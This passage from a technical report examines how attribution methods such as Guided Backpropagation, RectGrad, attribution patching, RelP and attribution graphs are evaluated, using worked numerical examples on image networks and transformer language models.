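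These results undermine much of the earlier evidence from constant fill-ins, including the experiments by Hooker and colleagues and by Kim and colleagues. They don't show whether RectGrad would do better or worse, because Rong and colleagues didn't test it. Agreement between tests doesn't prove accuracy either, because both tests could give smooth maps higher scores.

### Can two good tests disagree?

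A correlation of 0.61 leaves plenty of disagreement, some of which may be legitimate. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) prove in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that common measures of faithfulness can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Two of the measures they consider resemble the removal tests. Comprehensiveness is how far the score falls after deleting the features an explanation selects, and higher is better. Sufficiency is how far the score falls after deleting everything else, and lower is better.

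Redundant features are enough to make them conflict. Suppose features A and B are duplicates, so the network needs only one. The network's score is 0.9 if the input includes a third feature, C, and at least one duplicate, 0.5 if it includes a duplicate but not C, and 0.1 if it includes neither duplicate.

| Selected feature | Score after deleting it | Comprehensiveness | Score after keeping only it | Sufficiency |
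|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

C scores higher than A when features are deleted, because B can replace A, but A scores higher when only one feature is kept, because C is useless alone. Both measurements are valid. The deletion result is the relevant one for someone who wants to know what would overturn the prediction, and the other is relevant for someone who wants to know which evidence best supports it on its own.

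Shanklin and colleagues argue that the purpose of the explanation must determine the choice of measure. They apply this to the notices US lenders must send when they refuse credit, which have to list the principal reasons for the decision. Even there, the rules settle only some of the choices. For attribution maps in general, a claim that one method is "more faithful" means little unless the person making it names the test, the order and the fill-in.

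### Tests with a known answer

If the experimenter builds the data, the correct ranking can be known in advance. Hooker and colleagues checked ROAR this way, with 16 features of which only four carried information about the label:

x = az/10 + dη + ε/10, and the label is 1 if z > 0

Here z, η and the entries of ε are random numbers. The vector a is nonzero only in its first four entries, so only those features contain the signal z. The vector d adds η, a much stronger distractor, to all 16 features. They then tested the worst possible ranking, which puts the 12 uninformative features first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, as if the ranking were good. With retraining, accuracy didn't fall until the test had removed those 12 features, 75 percent of the total, and started removing the informative ones.

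Hooker and colleagues take this as proof that retraining is necessary. But the original model may have used the 12 "uninformative" features. They contain η, so a model can use them to estimate the distractor and subtract it from the other four. Deleting them would then ruin its predictions, and a test without retraining would correctly show this. The retrained model can instead cancel the distractor using only the four informative features.

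A linear model with two features makes the distinction clearer. Kindermans, a co-author of the ROAR paper, had used such a model with other colleagues to criticize gradient-based explanations. Let x₁ = s + d and x₂ = d, where s is the signal the model must output and d is a distractor. The only linear model that always outputs s is x₁ − x₂. Its gradient is (1, −1) for every input, so both features get equal magnitude, although x₂ contains no signal. The model has no ReLU, so DeconvNet and Guided Backpropagation return this same map.

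The products with the input are no better at finding the signal:

| Signal s | Distractor d | Input (x₁, x₂) | Output | Gradient × input | RectGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | (5, 3) | 2 | (5, −3) | (5, 0) |
| 2 | −3 | (−1, −3) | 2 | (−1, 3) | (0, 3) |

With no hidden ReLUs, RectGrad reduces to its last step, which sets negative products to zero. For two inputs with the same signal and the same output, it highlights the feature that carries the signal in one and the feature that doesn't in the other.

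Whether highlighting x₂ is a failure depends on what the map is for. The model uses x₂, so a description of the model should mention it. But a map that highlights x₂ would mislead a biologist who wants to know which gene carries information about a disease. Perturbation tests on the original network measure how much the network depends on a feature, while ROAR measures whether the data still contain the information needed for the prediction without that feature.

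Planted features extend the idea to images, as in Birchfield's experiment with the white square. In *Quantitative Evaluations on Saliency Methods*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2020) used a larger collection of such images, made by pasting objects such as dogs into photographs of scenes. One network learns to name the object and another to name the scene. The test averages the attribution over the object's pixels for each network, then subtracts the scene network's average from the object network's. If the averages are 0.5 and 2, the difference is 1.5. A method that highlights the dog equally for both networks gets 0, however well it outlines the dog.

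Li and colleagues compared attribution methods, including the gradient, Guided Backpropagation and Integrated Gradients, on faithfulness, localization and stability. No method was best on every measure, but Grad-CAM and RISE, which Petsiuk and colleagues developed, did fairly well on most. The pasted-object test avoids fill-ins and retraining on damaged images. It assumes that the scene network ignores the object, which may be false if dogs appear more often in some scenes than in others.

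Many recent benchmarks use outlines drawn by people instead. Cedro and Chlebus (2026), in *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*, compared attribution maps from 11 networks with outlines of pets and of disease on chest X-rays. They tested five methods, including Integrated Gradients and Grad-CAM, but the plain gradient was the only one from this report's main line. Larger networks mostly didn't score better than smaller ones. Some networks also predicted well while almost none of the attribution fell inside the outline. We can't tell from the outline whether those maps were wrong or the networks were relying on something else in the X-ray, such as a text marker. In the pneumothorax images, the disease covers only 1.4 percent of the picture on average, so either explanation is plausible.

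### Passing here and failing randomization

RectGrad had the best retraining scores in Kim and colleagues' experiments. In Khakzar and colleagues' ResNet-50 experiment, however, its maps failed the weight randomization test, behaving like Guided Backpropagation's. Khakzar and colleagues correctly describe RectGrad as thresholding activation times gradient, whereas an incorrect description of the rule left Sixt and colleagues' result in doubt.

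The two results can both be right, as they were for SplitLRP. A perturbation test measures whether the highlighted pixels matter to a trained network, regardless of how the method found them. For example, a "map" could be the same bright circle in the middle of every photograph. Most ImageNet photographs have their subject near the centre, so removing the circle would probably hurt the prediction more than removing random pixels. The circle would also pass a test that removes the corners first. But it would be identical for a random network, because it doesn't depend on the network.

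Guided Backpropagation and RectGrad depend on the trained network, but their maps tend to show the edges of prominent objects, as both the image-recovery and alignment theories predict. Removing those edges can lower the score even if the map would mark the same edges for another class.

A random ranking is therefore too easy to beat to be a good control. Hooker and colleagues' edge filter is a better control because it finds prominent edges without using the network. On ImageNet, Guided Backpropagation did slightly better than the filter when the test removed the top 10 percent of pixels, but clearly worse when it removed the top 90 percent.

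Using photographs with two objects would make it harder for a map to pass the test by outlining whatever is in the picture. For a photograph of a cat next to a dog, the experimenter could remove the highest-ranked pixels in the "cat" map and record both logits. If the map explains the choice of class, the "cat" logit should fall much further than the "dog" logit, and removing the top pixels in the "dog" map should lower the "dog" logit more. If a map outlines both animals, removing its top pixels would lower both logits.

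## Do these methods work on transformers and other networks without ReLUs?

The ordinary gradient exists in any network whose operations are differentiable, so gradient maps work on transformers unchanged. Gradient × input also works, although its scores are no longer guaranteed to sum to the logit. DeconvNet, Guided Backpropagation and RectGrad are harder to apply because each is a rule for backpropagating through ReLUs, which many transformers don't have.

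### What the rules take from the ReLU

A ReLU has a slope of either 0 or 1, and it never outputs a negative number. Guided Backpropagation relies on the slope being 0 or 1, since it treats every unit as either on or off. RectGrad relies on the output not being negative, because the product of activation and backward signal has the same sign as the signal only if activations can't be negative. DeconvNet doesn't multiply by the slope, which makes no difference at an active ReLU, where the slope is 1, but does wherever the slope has another value.

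Many transformers use the GELU (Gaussian error linear unit) instead:

GELU(z) = z · Φ(z)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which also appeared in the softened ReLU rule. For large positive or negative z, the GELU is almost the same as a ReLU. In between, it curves smoothly and dips below zero, reaching a minimum of about −0.17 near z = −0.75. Its slope is negative to the left of that point.

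Suppose the third unit of the four-unit network were a GELU with a pre-activation of −1. Its activation would be −0.159 and its slope −0.083. Its backward signal R is 3, and the last column shows the result for R = −3.

| Rule | Signal passed down if R = 3 | If R = −3 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient: slope · R | −0.25 | 0.25 |
| Guided Backpropagation, sign check before multiplying by the slope | −0.25 | 0 |
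| Guided Backpropagation, sign check after multiplying by the slope | 0 | 0.25 |
| Guided Backpropagation, R passes only if a > 0 and R > 0 | 0 | 0 |
| RectGrad, τ = 0, R passes unchanged | 0 | −3 |
| RectGrad, τ = 0, R multiplied by the slope | 0 | 0.25 |

The three versions of Guided Backpropagation are identical at a ReLU but all differ at this GELU, so "Guided Backpropagation on a transformer" is ambiguous unless the writer specifies the version.

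When R is −3, RectGrad's importance score is (−0.159) · (−3) = 0.48. This exceeds the threshold, so RectGrad passes a signal of −3. The true gradient there is 0.25, so the signal is twelve times too large and has the wrong sign. RectGrad with a threshold of zero is therefore no longer the same as Guided Backpropagation × input. The percentile setting also has a different effect with GELU, whose activations are almost never exactly zero. In a ReLU layer, many scores are exactly zero, which is why a wide range of percentiles gave the same map.

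### What the software returns

Captum, a library of attribution methods for PyTorch networks, includes Guided Backpropagation and DeconvNet (under the name Deconvolution). For both methods, it attaches a small function, or hook, to every module of type `torch.nn.ReLU`. The Guided Backpropagation hook sets negative values to zero after the backward signal is multiplied by the ReLU's slope. The Deconvolution hook ignores the slope and sets negative values to zero in the signal from the layer above.

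Captum attaches hooks only to ReLU modules, so if a network uses only GELUs, both methods return the ordinary gradient. The same happens if the programmer applied the ReLU by calling a function, because the call creates no module to attach a hook to. With the four-unit network written that way, Captum's Guided Backpropagation would return (1, −0.5) at the input (2, 1) instead of (2, 0.5). In a network that mixes the two styles, the modified rule would apply only at the ReLUs written as modules.

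The documentation warns about ReLUs called as functions, but the program does not check for them. It always issues the same message about setting hooks on ReLU activations, even if there are none. Someone comparing methods on a vision transformer could therefore report that Guided Backpropagation and the gradient agree perfectly, when the software had computed the gradient twice. Identical maps from the two methods are a good reason to check how the network was written.

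### Attention and normalization

Even a good rule for GELUs would cover only part of a transformer. A transformer language model represents each token (a word or piece of a word) as a list of numbers. Each attention layer contains several heads, which copy information between tokens by taking weighted sums, with weights also computed from the tokens. Small feed-forward networks called MLPs, which contain the GELUs, then process each token separately. Every attention layer and MLP adds its output to a running total called the residual stream, and normalization layers keep the numbers at a similar scale.

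Attention and the gated MLPs in many recent models multiply two quantities that both depend on the input. Gradient × input counts such a product twice. If u = 3, v = 4 and the output is u · v = 12, each factor gets a score of 12, and the scores sum to 24.

Normalization subtracts the mean from a list of numbers and divides by their standard deviation, so (3, 1) and its double, (6, 2), both become (1, −1). Because the output doesn't depend on the input's scale, the gradient × input scores for each output sum to zero. In this two-number example, the gradient itself is zero, although the first output is 1. If the backward pass instead treats the standard deviation as a constant, the gradient of the first output is (0.5, −0.5), and the scores for (3, 1) are 1.5 and −0.5, which sum to the output, 1, as they should.

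None of the ReLU rules offers a replacement for these steps. Adding a sign check at the MLPs would still let negative signals through attention and the residual stream. The proofs that Guided Backpropagation reconstructs its input don't cover such a hybrid, so it is unclear how sharp or class-specific its maps would be. The ordinary gradient needs no special rule for these steps, and its maps for a vision transformer changed completely when researchers randomized the weights.

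### Gradient times activation inside language models

Researchers who study language models often ask which components inside the network produced an answer, rather than which input tokens did. Activation patching tests this directly. Suppose a model completes "City: Barcelona, Country:" with "Spain". The researcher runs the model on a second prompt, with Beijing in place of Barcelona, and stores the activations. They then rerun the first prompt with one component's activation replaced by its stored value and record how much the score for "Spain" changes.

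Each component needs its own run. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neurons to test in the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla on a prompt of 1,024 tokens, since every neuron counts separately at every position. Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed, estimates all the effects at once:

estimated effect = (a′ − a) · R

Here a is the component's activation on the first prompt, a′ is its activation on the second, and R is the ordinary backward signal on the first. If a′ is zero, the estimate is −a · R, which is RectGrad's importance score with the sign reversed. The method needs two forward passes and one backward pass for any number of components, and it doesn't block any signals during the backward pass. Researchers apply any threshold afterward, when they rank the estimates and patch the top ones directly to confirm them.

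The estimate assumes that the slope is constant from a to a′, but often it isn't. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) compared the estimates with direct patching for the five components with the largest true effects, across 14 combinations of model and task. The average error was between 7 and 69 percent of the range of true effects, depending on the combination.

Attribution patching ranks attention heads more accurately than it estimates the sizes of their effects. In one well-studied task, the model must complete a sentence such as "Anna and Tom went to the shop. Tom gave a book to" with the name of the person who receives the object. In GPT-2, attribution patching found 19 of the 20 attention heads that direct patching ranked highest. But it ranked a head already known to detect repeated words 27th instead of 7th, because it estimated the head's effect at less than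 a quarter of the true value.

### Two ways to miss an important component

Kramár and colleagues found two common reasons why attribution patching overlooks important components. One is saturated attention, where a head already gives a token almost all its attention. Small changes to the token's attention score then barely affect its attention weight, but a large change can remove that weight entirely.

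A token's attention weight follows an S-shaped curve, 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), where s is the token's score relative to the others. At s = 6, the weight is 0.998 and the slope is 0.0025. If patching lowers s to −2, the weight falls by 0.88, but the gradient-based estimate is only 0.02. One fix is to calculate the new attention weights exactly and use the gradient only for the rest of the network. Doing this for all heads takes less compute than two extra forward passes.

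The other cause is cancellation. Suppose a component raises the score by 10 directly and lowers it by 9 through a later layer, so its true effect is 1. If the gradient overestimates the indirect part by a tenth, the estimated effect is 10 − 9.9 = 0.1, and the component drops far down the ranking. Their remedy, GradDrop, repeats the backward pass once for each layer, setting the gradient through that layer's output to zero. It then adds up the absolute values of the estimates and divides by the number of layers minus one.

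In a five-layer network, dropping the later layer that cancels the effect gives 10, dropping the component's own layer gives 0, and dropping each of the other three gives 0.1. The result is 10.3/4, or about 2.6, which is too high but ranks the component high enough for someone to test it. Unlike RectGrad, which blocks signals because their scores are low, GradDrop blocks every signal through a layer, whatever its size or sign, and restores it for the next pass.

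The two fixes together make up AtP\*. On language models with up to 12 billion parameters, it missed fewer important components than attribution patching. Kramár and colleagues measured how many runs it takes to find and confirm the largest effects, so they tested how well the method ranks components. They present no evidence on how closely the estimated effect sizes match the true ones. GradDrop also helped less when they averaged over many prompts, because cancellation tends to depend on the prompt. For estimating the effects of MLP neurons averaged over many prompts, they recommend plain attribution patching.

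### Relevance patching

Relevance patching, or RelP, changes the backward pass itself. Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, keep the difference a′ − a but replace R with a signal computed by rules from layer-wise relevance propagation:

- **GELU:** treat Φ(z) as a constant, so that T = Φ(z) · R.
- **Normalization:** treat the standard deviation as a constant.
- **Gated products:** give each factor half of its usual signal, which removes the double counting.
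- **Weighted sums:** use the ordinary gradient.

Another rule, for attention, treats the attention weights as constants, but Jafari and colleagues didn't use it in their experiments. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) stresses that the forward pass stays the same, and describes the method as a replacement model with a modified backward pass.

RelP's GELU rule is the softened ReLU rule with σ = 1, which fits the GELU exactly. At z = −1, it multiplies the signal by 0.159, while the gradient multiplies it by −0.083. If patching moves z from −1 to 0, the GELU's output rises by 0.159, as RelP predicts, while the gradient predicts a fall of 0.083. If z moves to 2 instead, the output rises by 2.11, but RelP predicts a rise of only 0.48, and the gradient predicts a fall of 0.25. Because Φ is always positive, the rule never reverses a signal's sign at a GELU. Unlike Guided Backpropagation, it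 also never discards a signal for being negative.

Jafari and colleagues tested RelP on 100 prompt pairs from the task of naming the recipient. The table gives the correlation with direct patching, first for attribution patching and then for RelP.

| Model | Residual stream | Attention outputs | MLP outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.75 / 0.97 | 0.98 / 0.96 | 0.20 / 0.99 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.74 / 0.85 | 0.46 / 0.97 | 0.01 / 0.96 |
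| Pythia-410M | 0.70 / 0.87 | 0.88 / 0.90 | 0.50 / 0.95 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.39 / 0.77 | 0.94 / 0.96 | 0.91 / 0.95 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.23 / 0.55 | 0.40 / 0.57 | 0.47 / 0.62 |

RelP did better than attribution patching in every case except the attention outputs of GPT-2 small, and much better on MLP outputs in the GPT-2 models. On Qwen2-7B, the largest model tested, its correlation was only 0.55 to 0.62, so the near-perfect results for small models may not extend to larger ones. Correlation also ignores scale, so estimates that were all half the true effect would score 1.

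RelP's backward pass has no threshold, but Jafari and colleagues apply one afterward to find circuits, which are small sets of components that together produce a behaviour. They keep only components whose score exceeds a chosen value, set the rest to their average activations, and measure how much of the behaviour remains. The components can be individual neurons or features, which are activation patterns picked out by a separate network trained on the model's activations. In a 70-million-parameter model that had to match verbs to their subjects, about 100 features accounted for most of the performance, while about 1,500 neurons were needed to account for half. RelP's circuits preserved the behaviour about as well as those from Integrated Gradients, which needed ten steps.

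### Correcting the error instead

Zhang and Wang argue that most of the error in attribution patching comes from how the rest of the network responds to the change, not from the nonlinearity at the patched component. The curvature of the component's own activation function was almost uncorrelated (0.04) with the curvature that mattered, and using it to correct the estimates produced errors above 750 percent. This is a problem for fixes that correct only for the patched component's nonlinearity. It may affect RelP less, because RelP changes the rule at every GELU and normalization layer the signal passes through, but Zhang and Wang did not include RelP in their comparison.

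Their own correction adds the next term of the Taylor series, ½ δᵀHδ, where δ = a′ − a and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the score. For a score of a² and a change in a from 1 to 3, the gradient estimate is 2 · 2 = 4 and the correction is ½ · 2 · 2² = 4. Their sum, 8, is the true change in the score. When the change is too large for one step, they split it into several smaller changes and correct each. The table gives the error, in percent, for the five most important components. In the "names" task the model names the recipient, and in the "facts" task it completes a factual statement.

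| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.8 | 57.0 | 56.9 |

The correction works very well for names but hardly at all for facts. On Pythia-410M, a single step overshoots and more than doubles the error.

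To save time, Zhang and Wang correct only the estimates they expect to be bad, which they identify by dividing the size of the correction by the size of the original estimate. On Pythia-410M, a cutoff of 0.3 flagged 89 percent of the components whose estimates were off by more than half, but only 36 percent of all flagged components were that far off.

A newer approach measures a few effects directly and uses them to correct the other estimates. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) observed that on a single prompt, the errors of many components tend to have the same sign. They patch a small, varied sample of neurons and add the median error to every estimate they haven't checked. If the errors in the sample are 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 3, for example, every other estimate goes up by 0.55, and the extreme value has little influence. They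 use their remaining measurements to patch the neurons with the largest estimates.

On Gemma-2-9B, this reduced the average error by 17 to 26 percent compared with using the same computing time only on the largest estimates. On a 32-billion-parameter model, it reduced the error by 14 to 18 percent while measuring only 1 percent of the neurons. The sample has to be representative. Taking the median from the neurons with the largest estimates instead increased the error in eight of nine settings.

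Corrections learned on earlier prompts were less reliable. They cut the error in average effects by 75 to 79 percent for factual statements but raised it by 52 percent for one model on the names task.

### Attribution graphs

Attribution patching gives each component one number. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, also calculate how components affect each other, and draw the result as a graph. They first train a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce the outputs of a language model's MLPs using features, only a few of which are active at a time. These features, which are usually easier to interpret than neurons, become the nodes of the graph.

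The backward pass then blocks the gradient at three places: the outputs of the original MLPs, the attention weights, and the denominators in the normalization layers. Blocking it at the attention weights means treating them as constants, as in RelP's optional rule. The signal can still travel through the values that attention copies and through the residual stream. With everything else frozen, the effect of one feature on another is linear:

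edge from s to t = activation of s · weight from s to t

The weight is the derivative of t's pre-activation with respect to s, so each edge is again gradient times activation. If s has an activation of 3 and the weight is 0.5, the edge is 1.5. The edges into a feature add up to its pre-activation, which restores something like completeness in a network with attention.

A graph for even a short prompt can have millions of edges. Ameisen and colleagues prune it by keeping the nodes and edges that most influence the output, directly or indirectly. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and reduces the share of behaviour the graph explains by 20 percent. Unlike RectGrad, their method removes nothing until it has calculated the full graph, so the remaining edges keep their values.

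How well the graph describes the original model is harder to establish. With the largest transcoder in place of its MLPs, an 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the original on 50 percent of test prompts. For each prompt's graph, the researchers add error terms that make the activations and outputs match exactly, but two networks can match on one prompt and still compute the answer in different ways. They therefore test the graph by changing a feature in the original model and checking whether the other features and the output respond as predicted. They report that the responses were generally qualitatively consistent with the predictions, with some deviations.

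The graphs also don't show why attention moved information from one token to another. For example, when the model completed an acronym for "The National Digital Analytics Group", the word "National" had little influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the word mainly affected the attention weights, which the method holds fixed.

### Checking an estimate by intervening

Attribution patching, AtP\* and RelP each predict the result of a particular experiment, so anyone with access to the network can run it and measure the prediction error. With the Python package circuit-tracer, described in *Attribution graphs and circuit tracing for language model interpretability*, users can check attribution graphs in a similar way by setting features to chosen values and observing how the output changes.

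Most image maps don't give such a definite prediction. A bright pixel in a Guided Backpropagation map doesn't imply any particular change in the logit. Removal tests also have to fill in what they remove with artificial values, whereas activation patching uses a value that the component produced on another real prompt. This reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it, because the network may never have combined that value with the rest of its activations.

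Even attributions that match direct patching are a limited measure of a component's importance. The effect of patching depends on the second prompt and on the score the researcher chose, and patching one component at a time may miss components that can substitute for each other. Kramár and colleagues note that later components may change their behaviour to compensate for the patched one, which makes it look less important than its direct contribution suggests.

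### Guided Backpropagation in recent use

Guided Backpropagation is still used on networks that do have ReLUs. The 2025 study *Explainable Deep Learning-based Classification of Wolff-Parkinson-White Electrocardiographic Signals* trained a small convolutional network to locate an abnormal electrical pathway in the heart. It used 8,842 simulated electrocardiograms, each with 12 leads that record the heart's activity from different angles. All came from a computer model of one healthy person's heart, with pathways added at different places. The network assigned the pathway to one of 24 regions with 95 percent accuracy.

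The researchers computed maps with Guided Backpropagation, Grad-CAM and Guided Grad-CAM. They ranked the leads by importance, using the sum of each lead's absolute Guided Grad-CAM values, and lead V2 ranked first.

The expert who had generated the data inspected the maps and found that they highlighted parts of the heartbeat that the abnormal pathway is known to alter. The ranking also agreed with an earlier study of the same simulated data, in which V2 changed most when the pathway moved. The researchers take this as a sign that the network relies on real physiology, but they caution that V2's prominence may partly reflect the position of this one heart and its electrodes.

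Neither check shows that the network used V2. If Guided Backpropagation partly reconstructs its input, its maps will tend to highlight prominent features of the signal, and an expert would recognize those features whether or not the network depended on them. Agreement with the earlier study has the same weakness, because that study measured how the recordings vary, not how a classifier uses them. The researchers also explained only correct predictions, so the maps can't explain the network's errors.

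The researchers report no test with random weights and no test that removes the highlighted parts of the signal. Both would be easy with a network of three convolutional layers. To see whether the ranking predicts the loss of accuracy, they could replace V2 with its average over all recordings, then do the same with lead I, which ranked as the least informative. They suggest training smaller networks on only the most important leads to save computation. Comparing these with networks trained on randomly chosen leads would be a keep-and-retrain test of the ranking.
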